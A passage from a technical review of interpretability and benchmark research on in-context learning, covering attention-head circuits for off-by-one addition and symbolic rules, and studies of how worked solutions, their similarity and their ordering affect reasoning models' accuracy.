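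Even when the correct answer is excluded from the demonstrations, models that read numbers digit by digit, such as Gemma-2-9B, can still learn its last digit from them. For example, 120+136=257 shows that when the ordinary sum ends in 6, the answer ends in 7, which would help with any other query whose ordinary sum ends in 6. Llama-3 reads each number up to 999 as a single token, so its score is better evidence that a model can apply the extra step to a sum it has not seen altered. Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B also did better when the correct answer appeared among the demonstrations, which suggests that they copy it when they can.

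### Tracing the extra step

Ye and colleagues did most of their detailed work on Gemma-2-9B, using numbers from 0 to 9. They used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching, to find the heads responsible for the extra step. An ordinary patch changes one value and lets the change affect every later component, so it doesn't show which route the change took to the answer. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination.

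They first ran the model on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums. In the off-by-one run, they replaced one head's output with its output from the ordinary run and recorded how this changed a chosen destination, which could be the final logits or the value vectors of a later head. They then repeated the off-by-one run with only that recorded change to the destination. Because they could choose the destination, they could start from the answer and work backwards.

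For the query 3+3, they measured how strongly the model preferred the ordinary sum, and how far a patch moved it back towards that sum:

$$F = \text{logit}(6) - \text{logit}(7), \qquad r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

A patch with no effect has an $r$ of 0, and one that fully restores ordinary addition has an $r$ of −100%. In one set of tests, $F$ averaged 7.17 after ordinary demonstrations and −1.26 after off-by-one demonstrations. With those averages, a patch that raised $F$ from −1.26 to about 1.0 would have an $r$ of −27%, which Ye and colleagues report for one head in layer 39.

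Their account of the circuit has four stages:

| Components | Where they act | What they appear to do |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Each equals sign | Draft the ordinary sum |
| Eight previous-token heads, layers 29–38 | Each demonstrated answer | Look back at the equals sign, where the draft is, and record how the answer differs from it |
| Six function induction heads, layers 25–39 | The last equals sign | Attend to the demonstrated answers and bring back the difference |
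| Four consolidation heads, last two layers | The last equals sign | Weigh the draft against the altered answer |

At "1+1=", for instance, the model predicts 2, but the next token is 3. The previous-token heads record the difference at the position of the 3. At "3+3=", the model first computes 6, then the function induction heads retrieve the difference and change the 6 to a 7. The structure is the same as in the induction circuit, except that these heads retrieve a difference instead of a token.

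The layers at which the scores change fit this account. When Ye and colleagues applied the model's final matrix to earlier layers, the scores for ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to separate clearly only after layer 25. The preference for the ordinary sum fell sharply after layer 38.

Some details don't fit so well. One of the function induction heads is in layer 25, before all eight previous-token heads, so it can't use their output. When Ye and colleagues added the consolidation heads' outputs to a simple prompt, the combined effect favoured the unaltered number, which opposes the extra step. They say the exact role of these heads is still unclear.

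### Removing six heads

With 16 demonstrations, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues ablated the six function induction heads, replacing their outputs with their outputs on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

General damage cannot explain this, because the altered model added perfectly. Setting the heads' outputs to zero or replacing them with averages had the same effect, so the result did not depend on the original replacement outputs, which might have pushed the model towards ordinary addition because these heads support the ordinary sum when the demonstrations are correct. Removing the previous-token heads also restored ordinary addition almost completely.

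Ye and colleagues found similar heads in three other models. Llama-3-8B had only three function induction heads, and removing them restored ordinary addition, even with numbers up to 999. In Llama-2-7B, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding 2 than adding 1, which may be why that model scored only 6% on single-digit problems.

The heads in the table are necessary for the extra step but don't account for all of it. When Ye and colleagues kept these 18 heads and disabled the others' contribution to the extra step, $F$ was 0.56. This is 78.4% of the way from ordinary to off-by-one addition, but $F$ was still positive, meaning the model slightly favoured the ordinary sum on average. Adding six more heads raised the percentage to 89%, just enough to make $F$ negative. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, which may carry out the addition of 1 after the heads have signalled it.

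Ye and colleagues mention excluding matching answers only for their accuracy tests. The ablations in Gemma-2 used single digits, so one of the 16 demonstrations could easily have the same sum as the query. If that sum were 6, the model might find the earlier 6 that became a 7 and copy the 7. The outputs of individual heads are therefore important for telling whether the model shifts the sum or looks up an earlier answer.

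### How several heads make up "+1"

To see what each head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", which a model would normally complete with 3. They did this for every digit $x$ and recorded which digits became more or less likely. Each head produced only part of the effect. One raised the score of $x+1$, another raised the scores of all digits above $x$, a third lowered the score of $x$, and a fourth lowered the score of $x-1$. The table uses invented scores to show how such effects could combine when the drafted sum is 6.

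| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from ordinary addition | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Head that raises $x+1$ | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Head that raises everything above $x$ | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Head that lowers $x$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that lowers $x-1$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In Gemma-2, the combined output of nine heads (the six function induction heads and three weaker ones) shifted the model's preference from $x$ to $x+1$. The simple prompts contained no altered sums to look up, so this is good evidence that the heads encode a +1 shift.

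The demonstrations determine the size and direction of the shift as well as whether it happens. When the sums were off by −2, −1 or 2, some heads wrote a different shift, while others kept lowering the score of the ordinary sum. One head in layer 25 mainly handled shifts of two in either direction, and for shifts of one it only lowered the score of the ordinary sum.

These function induction heads may be related to the function vector heads described earlier. In Llama-2-7B, the function vector heads are all before layer 20, and the function induction heads are in the last three layers. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model uses the later heads when it has to finish one step before it can start the next.

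### Shifting letters

The same heads also contribute to tasks without numbers. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 multiple-choice questions in which every demonstrated answer was the letter after the correct one, so B became C. They also used a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Removing the six heads reduced accuracy to 12% on the shifted questions and 36% on a cipher with a shift of two. Also removing the three weaker heads reduced accuracy on both tasks to zero or nearly zero. The weaker heads may specialise in letters.

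However, the multiple-choice task is poor evidence that a model infers a general shift. With few answer letters and 16 demonstrations, the prompt probably shows each replacement several times. A model could reach B as its initial answer, find an earlier question where it had also reached B, and copy the C that followed. Ye and colleagues interpret earlier results from Halawi and colleagues, on news topics with rearranged labels, as this kind of conditional copying. The ablation shows that the same heads are involved in all these tasks, but they may not do the same thing in each.

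The cipher results also show that the ability is narrow. Gemma-2 did reasonably well with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13, and poorly with the rest, including −3. Thirteen is the shift in ROT13, a common way to hide spoilers and puzzle answers online, and three is the shift traditionally attributed to Julius Caesar. The model seems to have learned a few short or familiar shifts rather than a procedure that works for any number. On the addition task, models also generally did worse as the shift grew.

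### Base 8

Adding two-digit numbers in base 8 requires a shift from the base-10 answer that depends on whether a column carries. A column carries when its sum reaches 8, because base 8 has no digits above 7. In $25+16$, the last digits add up to eleven, which is one eight and three, so the answer is 43 instead of 41. In $60+16$, no column carries, so the answer is 76 in either base.

For the problems in this test, a model could get the right answer by adding as usual and then adding 2 if the last digits sum to 8 or more. Gemma-2 can do ordinary addition and can learn to add 2 from demonstrations, so here it only has to infer when to add the 2.

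Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 demonstrations of base-8 addition and tested 100 prompts of each kind. The table shows how often the model changed each digit of the ordinary sum.

| Sum of the last digits | Example | Correct change | No change | Last digit only | First digit only | Both digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16=76 | None | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50, not 48 | Both digits | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
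| 10 or more | 25+16=43, not 41 | Last digit | 83 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The model failed to make the right adjustment in 84% of cases where the last digits summed to 8 or 9, and in 83% where they summed to 10 or more. In 7% of cases it made a change when none was needed. It changed the sum more often when a change was needed, so it had picked up a little of the condition, but not enough to use it reliably. When Ye and colleagues removed the function induction heads, the model gave the ordinary sum on all 300 prompts.

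One possible explanation is that the heads average the differences they find in the demonstrations. Some base-8 demonstrations show a difference of 0 and others a difference of 2, so averaging would weakly push every answer in the same direction. A side experiment shows that a transformer can blend shifts this way, although in that case the blending came from training. Ye and colleagues trained a small model on an equal mixture of ordinary and off-by-two addition. Given off-by-one demonstrations, which it had never seen, the model was right 75.7% of the time. On its two training tasks, it scored only 16.0% and 10.6%. It had apparently learned to add 1 to every sum, whatever the demonstrations showed.

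Overall accuracy would have hidden much of the failure in base 8, because the ordinary sum is sometimes correct in base 8 too. The result is evidence against a general ability to infer procedures, at least in this model. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may be able to infer one extra step but not two, if recognising the condition counts as a separate step.

### Rules over arbitrary tokens

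Some rules concern only the relations between symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used prompts like this one:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The third item repeats the first, a pattern the researchers call ABA, so the answer is "ks". In the other pattern, ABB, the third item repeats the second. The tokens are random and no two demonstrations share any, so a model cannot rely on the tokens' meanings or on matching tokens across demonstrations. The answer appears in the prompt only as part of the query, and the model has to infer which of two tokens to repeat. Llama-3.1-70B did this correctly 95% of the time with two demonstrations.

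Yang and colleagues describe three groups of attention heads that do this in turn:

| Heads | Layers | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | From the third item of a demonstration to the earlier item it repeats | The place of that item, which serves as the variable A or B |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | From the end of the prompt to the third item of each demonstration | The variable that should come next |
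| Retrieval heads | Late | From the end of the prompt to the matching item in the query | The token itself |

At the second "iac", a symbol abstraction head finds the first "iac" and copies its position rather than the token itself. "Ptest" then gets the same variable as "iac", although the tokens have nothing in common. The symbolic induction heads predict that the query also needs an A, and the retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the query.

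To find these heads, the researchers patched activations between prompts that follow different rules but have the same answer. The table shows one demonstration from each prompt.

| Prompt | Demonstration | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac, ilege, iac | ks, ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege, iac, iac | ixe, ks | ks |
| ABA, with the variable patched in from ABB | iac, ilege, iac | ks, ixe | ixe |

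If a head carried the answer, patching it would change nothing, since the answer to both prompts is "ks". If it carried the variable, patching it should move the model towards "ixe", which is the answer to neither prompt. Patching the symbol abstraction heads or the symbolic induction heads moved the model towards "ixe". This is unusually clean evidence that these heads carry the variable, because the patch could not have transferred "ixe" as a ready-made answer.

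Other tests supported the account. A simple classifier trained to identify the rule from the outputs of the abstraction or induction heads was right more than 98% of the time on prompts with entirely new tokens. These outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads in any one group, starting with the most important, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed heads at random, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same effect.

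The same arrangement appeared in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and other Llama-3.1 models, all of which were nearly perfect with ten demonstrations. The older GPT-2 models did poorly and showed little sign of symbol abstraction heads. The arrangement also appeared in analogies between strings of letters (successor and predecessor relations) and between words (synonyms and antonyms), but the heads that mattered for the word analogies were often different. Models seem to use the same three stages for different relations, but with partly different components.

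### Are the symbolic heads something new?

In Llama-3.1-70B, literal and symbolic induction seem to use mostly different heads, since a head's scores for the two were barely correlated (0.11). Olsson and colleagues, however, had suggested that literal copying might be a special case of a more general algorithm that induction heads carry out.

Symbolic induction head scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function vector scores, so the symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that produce function vectors. This makes Yang and colleagues' result weaker evidence that the model learns a new procedure. They regard the result as evidence against the view that language models only retrieve approximate matches from their training data, and it does show that the model uses abstract variables. But the model could easily have learned "repeat the first item" and "repeat the second item" in training,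 and the demonstrations may only indicate which one to use.

Wessel's later paper, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, supports that reading. In three families of models, the three-stage circuit was already working when there were too few demonstrations for high accuracy, and individual heads contributed up to eight times as much with ten demonstrations as with one. Patching in activations from prompts with more demonstrations raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one demonstration and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. Patches at the induction stage worked even when the two prompts shared no tokens. Another version of the study, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, reports that function vectors alone could raise accuracy to as much as 86% without demonstrations. The models could evidently apply the rule before they saw any demonstrations,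 and the demonstrations strengthened the signal to use it.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one demonstration per prompt. They averaged the activations at the demonstration's third token for each rule and swapped one average for the other. When each model first reached 95% accuracy, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which the model gave the other rule's answer after the swap.

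| Different tokens in training | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | Close to 100% |

The models with small vocabularies at first solved the task using statistics of particular tokens, and switched to variables only after much longer training. Li and Webb also trained models on data in which each token always played the same part, either A or B. These models were almost perfect on similar prompts, but those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the researchers swapped the parts at test time. A diverse set of tokens made such shortcuts less useful.

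These small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, as the larger models did, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, later layers rotated the vectors for the two query tokens according to the rule, so that the correct one ended up where the model reads its answer. Even plain MLPs, which have no attention, reached a flip rate of 100%. The swap therefore detects whether a network has a variable for the rule, but many different circuits could produce the same result.

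### A transformer built by hand

Researchers can also prove that a transformer can follow rules over symbols by building one that does. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wrote a program for filling in templates and compiled it into the weights of a modified transformer. Given one example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the model must turn "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The same program works on strings of meaningless symbols.

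The residual stream at each position stores several variables, such as which part of the template a token belongs to. Each layer applies one rule of the form "if these variables have these values, set those variables to those values". Matching a query vector to a key vector tests the condition, and the value vector makes the change. With enough such rules the system can compute anything a computer can, so attention does not in principle limit a transformer to reusing earlier answers.

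Unlike a standard transformer, the network has no MLPs, and each of its heads attends to only one position. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their result is about what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn. The result doesn't show that any trained language model works this way.

### Abstract matching or a learned procedure?

Both circuits in the trained language models depend on matching. The function induction heads in Gemma-2 attend to earlier tokens that follow an equals sign, and the symbolic induction heads in Llama attend to the last item of each demonstration. Both kinds of head match tokens by their position in the example, not by how similar the inputs are. They retrieve a relation, such as "one more than expected" or "the same as the first item".

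This fits the rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed for fuzzy induction, but that rule is so broad that almost any use of demonstrations would count as pattern matching. It is more useful to distinguish between reusing an earlier answer and applying an operation to the new input. By that standard, off-by-one addition is a small case of procedure learning, in which the model uses matching to carry the operation from the demonstrations to the query.

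The ABA task is closer to task recognition, because the model may have already learned the whole rule. In off-by-one addition, the model has also learned both steps, but it must infer from the prompt that they are combined and how large the shift is. This requires more than selecting a known task, although there is only one extra step and the shift is usually small. On base-8 addition, which uses nearly the same steps but adds a condition, Gemma-2 usually did ordinary addition instead.

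## Do models use the steps in worked solutions?

In off-by-one addition, a model has to infer the extra step from the answers alone. A prompt with worked solutions also shows the steps, so a model that can learn procedures from prompts should be able to learn more from it. Researchers have tested whether models use the steps by altering them and checking whether the models' answers change. They have also varied the choice, number and order of solutions in the prompt.

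### Invalid and irrelevant steps

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the worked solutions in prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 of the problems. One demonstration says that Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and asks how many were left after they ate 35. The table shows how its solution changed and how often the model answered new questions correctly with each kind of prompt.

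| Steps in the demonstrations | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4 |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74 in total; 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5 |
| Invalid | The sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5 |
| In the wrong order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left, and so on | 23.1 |
| About something else | Patricia's hair needs to be 19 + 31 = 50 inches; 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0 |

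Demonstrations with invalid steps kept 73% of the benefit of those with valid steps. When the model reached the right answer, its own steps were nearly always valid, so it wasn't following the reasoning in the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues point out that if the demonstrations were meant to teach invalid reasoning, the model failed to learn it. It already knew how to solve such problems, and the demonstrations mainly got it to write out steps about the question. But it did copy some features of the demonstrations. When their steps were irrelevant to the questions they were supposed to answer, 15 of the 20 outputs the researchers checked were also irrelevant to the question the model was given.

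*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Prompts with illogical worked solutions did nearly as well as prompts with logical ones, and better than prompts with answers alone.

These results favour task recognition, but only for problems the model could already solve. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on worked solutions to the same kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues therefore called for tests on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

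### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Newer models can solve many more problems without any demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B usually did as well with no demonstrations as with eight, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the apparent benefit of worked solutions on GSM8K came from the grading. Common evaluation tools take the last number in an output as the answer, and they often misread outputs that put the answer in a box, as instructed. Demonstrations led models to use a format the tools could read, so their reasoning appeared to improve. Replacing half the text in the solutions with "XXX" usually made little difference. With corrected grading, older models such as Llama-2-7B still gained substantially from the solutions.

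Reasoning models may even do worse with demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" their model's performance, and they advise users to describe the problem without examples.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with demonstrations that should have been close to ideal. For each question, they retrieved similar problems with DeepSeek-R1's full solutions. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered the accuracy of five reasoning models by roughly 6–16%, and three demonstrations lowered it by up to 35%. Two of the five models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't fully explain the drop.

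Wang and colleagues suggest that models copy steps from problems that only look similar, and fail to carry over strategies that would help. One demonstration listed every pair of neighbours to rule out choosing both. The new problem prohibited only three occupied chairs in a row, but the model ruled out any two in a row.

Another of their examples is less convincing because the step they criticize is correct. The problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. They fault the model for concluding, from a similar step in the demonstration, that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions both sum to 18. The two sums add up to 36, so their difference is even, and because the number is divisible by 11, the difference must also be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would give one group of four digits a sum of 7, but the smallest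 possible sum is 10, so the difference has to be 0. The model may still have copied the step without a good reason.

Models did better when Wang and colleagues made them extract the strategy in a separate step. The model first compared the demonstration problem with the new one and wrote down what might apply to the new one, then solved it without seeing the demonstration's solution. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME 2025 with this method, compared with 34% when it answered directly. The method also beat other ways of giving models extra computation, so the gain probably did not come only from extra reasoning. A model may be able to extract a strategy from a worked solution but fail to do so in an ordinary prompt.

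Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion about demonstrations. In their tests, five worked solutions raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 from 10% to 43.3%. But the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model 72.6% on that competition, so 10% is far below what the model can do. Without demonstrations, some outputs in Ge and colleagues' tests contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, while others contained hundreds of expressions of self-doubt. Demonstrations reduced these problems, but an instruction to think step by step also helped. On MATH, the instruction alone raised the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy from 42.3% to 75.6%, and worked solutions raised it to 79%, so most of the gain didn't require demonstrated steps.

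Demonstrations can still teach a reasoning model how to apply a dataset's labels. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five sentiment levels rose from 76.8% with no demonstrations to 91.3% with 30. The boundaries between neighbouring levels are partly a convention of the dataset, which the model can't work out through more reasoning.

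### Up to 128 worked solutions

Chung and colleagues make the main case that models learn procedures from worked solutions. They put up to 128 solutions in each prompt, on tasks that included geometry and number theory problems from MATH and questions about detective novels from DetectiveQA. Adding solutions had erratic effects on non-reasoning models, and even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, sometimes got worse. The reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved. Their improvement is compatible with the advice from DeepSeek-R1's developers to leave out demonstrations, because 128 demonstrations could work better than 16 and still worse than none.

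The table gives accuracy, in percent, for two other reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-5.2.

| Model and task | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| gpt-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| gpt-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
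| gpt-5.2, DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Only gpt-5.2 on DetectiveQA improved steadily. On geometry, Qwen3-14B gained nothing from the first 64 solutions and then eight points from the next 64, which would be unusual if it learned a little from each.

Chung and colleagues also found that Qwen3-14B scored 7.3 points lower on geometry with its thinking mode off. But thinking also helps these models on mathematics without demonstrations, so the drop doesn't show that the model used thinking to learn from the demonstrations. With thinking on, the model wrote 24% fewer thinking tokens when given 128 solutions than when given 16. Chung and colleagues suggest that it had absorbed the methods and needed less deliberation. It may also have imitated the length of the solutions, which is how Ge and colleagues explain a similar shortening in their tests.

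The geometry scores are surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B scored between 57.6% and 67% with worked solutions, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives it 97.4% on a sample of 500 problems from the whole of MATH, and 87.4% with thinking off. Geometry may be harder than average, but the grading could also have lowered the scores. Chung and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a correct answer in a different form could count as wrong. If so, worked solutions would raise scores partly by showing the expected form, much as Cheng and colleagues found on GSM8K.

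### The same solution for every problem

To test directly whether the steps matter, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer in the geometry prompts but replaced every solution with the one for the first problem. If the first problem is about a hexagon, the same argument about a hexagon appears in all 128 demonstrations, each time followed by that question's own answer. Each score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of the 479 geometry problems in MATH's test set, so the table also gives the counts.

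| Model | Solutions in the prompt | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Their own | 57.62% (276) | 67.01% (321) | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | The first problem's | 57.62% (276) | 65.76% (315) | 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | Their own | 66.17% (317) | 73.07% (350) | 33 |
| Qwen3-14B | The first problem's | 67.01% (321) | 70.56% (338) | 17 |

With 128 demonstrations, the smaller model solved 6 fewer problems when the prompts lacked the right steps, and the larger one solved 12 fewer. Chung and colleagues call this direct evidence that models absorb procedures. But the smaller model kept 8.1 of the 9.4 percentage points it had gained between 16 and 128 demonstrations, and the larger one kept about 3.6 of 6.9. Those parts of the gain did not depend on the right steps. The altered prompts still showed the form of the answers, so they could have helped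 the models pass exact-match grading as much as the original prompts did.

The losses could also be chance. Suppose that $b$ problems went from right to wrong when the solutions changed, and $c$ went from wrong to right. A standard test compares the net loss with the number of problems that changed:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

A $z$ of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. A net loss of 12 problems reaches it only if no more than about 36 switched between right and wrong, and a net loss of 6 only if no more than about 9 did. Chung and colleagues report only the totals, not how many problems switched. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B made almost exactly the same number of errors on the 1,319 GSM8K problems with and without demonstrations, but 183 problems (14%) switched. At that rate, about 66 geometry problems would switch, and a net loss of 12 would give a $z$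 of about 1.5.

Another comparison is more favourable to Chung and colleagues' interpretation. Across five random orders of 128 number theory solutions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 points for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B's loss of 1.25 points is therefore about what a change of order might cause, but Qwen3-14B's loss of 2.5 points is about three times its standard deviation.

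Even if the larger model's loss is real, its cause is unclear. Repeating one solution removes the correct steps, but also the variety of the demonstrations and their relevance to the questions. Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant steps hurt text-davinci-002's performance much more than invalid ones did, although their irrelevant solutions also had different final answers. Repetition would also hurt a model that copied steps from similar problems, because it would have only one solution to copy.

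### Why similar questions can hurt

Chung and colleagues also compared demonstrations whose questions were most and least similar to the query, averaging the results over five models. Similar demonstrations helped on BANKING77, where models sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, similar demonstrations worked worse than both dissimilar ones and an unselected set.

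In one of their examples, the query describes a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90°, and the task is to find the distance from that point to the far end of the 80 side. The longest side is 100, so similar triangles give $80^2/100 = 64$. The retrieved demonstration is also about right-angled triangles, but theirs have angles of 30° and 60°. Its solution halves a length twice, from 24 to 12 to 6, a method that doesn't work for the query.

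They conclude that scaled-up pattern matching is a poor explanation of how models use worked solutions. The result shows that matching on the wording of questions is a poor way to solve these problems, but models may do it anyway. Dissimilar demonstrations usually have the wrong method too, so a model that ignored the wording should do no worse with similar ones. The harm from similar demonstrations suggests that models copy from problems that look alike, as in the chair problem in *From Harm to Help*. Alternatively, a set of similar problems may cover fewer methods, which would also hurt a model that was learning from the whole set.

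The advantage of similar demonstrations over random ones can shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, even in classification, where lookup is a good explanation. Chung and colleagues expected retrieval to make this advantage grow. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that retrieving similar demonstrations on BANKING77 improved accuracy over random selection by 51.5 points with one demonstration but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. A large random set is likely to contain similar examples anyway.

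*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found the same on a wider range of tasks. Across 18 datasets and three models, four methods of choosing demonstrations did significantly better than random choice in only 18 of 216 comparisons.

Some tasks seem to require more than finding a good match. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) separated tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks where a model has to use all the examples in the prompt. The best models did well on the first kind with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got much worse on the second kind at only 16,000. Based on Chung and colleagues' estimate of solution length, 128 geometry demonstrations take up roughly 100,000 tokens, so a model may have trouble combining what they contain.

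### The order of the solutions

Chung and colleagues also expected the order of worked solutions to matter, so they tried five random orders of the same demonstrations. Accuracy varied little between orders in classification, but in the reasoning tasks it varied more as they added demonstrations.

The trend was less consistent in a repeat of the test with new demonstrations. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3-14B on number theory it stayed between 0.3 and 0.9. A standard deviation estimated from five orderings is uncertain by about a third, so small changes are weak evidence of a trend.

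The order of demonstrations can also matter a great deal in classification. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 25.7 points on a task with 151 labels. Baek and colleagues, however, found almost no effect of order on four multiple-choice reasoning datasets. Average accuracy was 65.0% in random order, 64.1% with the most similar demonstrations first and 64.8% with them last. So sensitivity to order doesn't reliably distinguish learning from lookup.

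Chung and colleagues then looked for orders that work well. They used an embedding model to turn each demonstration into a vector $e_i$, and measured how sharply the sequence turns at each point:

$$\theta_i = \arccos\frac{(e_i-e_{i-1})\cdot(e_{i+1}-e_i)}{\lVert e_i-e_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}.$$

The angle is 0° if the next demonstration continues in the same direction and 180° if it doubles back. Across random orders of 128 demonstrations, smoother sequences tended to give higher accuracy (a correlation of about 0.55). This might have been because smooth sequences keep similar problems together. To control for that, the researchers arranged the same demonstrations in two ways that both kept neighbours close together, one with gentle turns and the other with sharp ones. The table shows how many percentage points higher accuracy was with the gentle turns.

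| Model and task | 16 solutions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2, geometry | 7.72 | 4.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| gpt-5.2, number theory | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.22 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 0.22 | 1.04 | 3.76 | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 6.11 | 3.34 | 2.96 | 0.93 |

The smoother order did better in all 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that order matters. However, its average advantage fell from 4.1 points with 16 solutions to 1.8 with 128. If order matters because a model builds up a procedure over a long sequence, the advantage should have grown. Compared with the original order, smooth ordering improved gpt-5.2's geometry score by as much as 5.4 points. But the model scored 81.2% with 16 smoothly ordered solutions and only 76.0% with 128, so the extra solutions seem to have lowered its score.

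A lookup that favours recent text could also produce such differences, and the reader heads that Gao and Gao studied do favour recent text. A smooth order and an abrupt one may end with different problems, and Chung and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effect of those final problems from the effect of the turns. Keeping the last few solutions the same in both orders would help separate the two effects.

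### Solutions that models write themselves

If a model learns from the steps, correct solutions should teach it more than wrong ones. Chung and colleagues compared MATH's own solutions with models' own solutions that ended in the wrong answer. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6% with the correct solutions and 35.6% with its own wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B scored 58.4% and 61.1%, respectively.

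A single mistake near the end can make the final answer wrong even when the earlier steps are right, so models could still have learned useful steps from the wrong solutions. Chung and colleagues suggest that a model learns best from demonstrations it can easily understand, and that it understands its own most easily.

Llama's results fit a simpler explanation better. The dataset's solutions may have led it to imitate a style of reasoning that it handles badly, while its own solutions let it work as usual. With its own wrong solutions, its accuracy hardly changed between 16 demonstrations (35.6%) and 90 (36.1%), so it apparently learned little from the extra ones. These results also suggest that the form of the final answer is not the only thing that matters, since the dataset's solutions show exactly the form that the grading expects but led to lower accuracy.

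Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory rose from 89.3% with 16 of its own solutions to 94.4% with 128. The model can't have learned a method from them that it couldn't already produce, but they may have helped it choose the right method.

A model does not always do better with more familiar solutions, such as its own. With 16 or 32 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B did better on number theory with a stronger model's solutions than with its own. But with 128, it scored 88.5% with its own solutions and 81.2% with the stronger model's.

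### A stronger test

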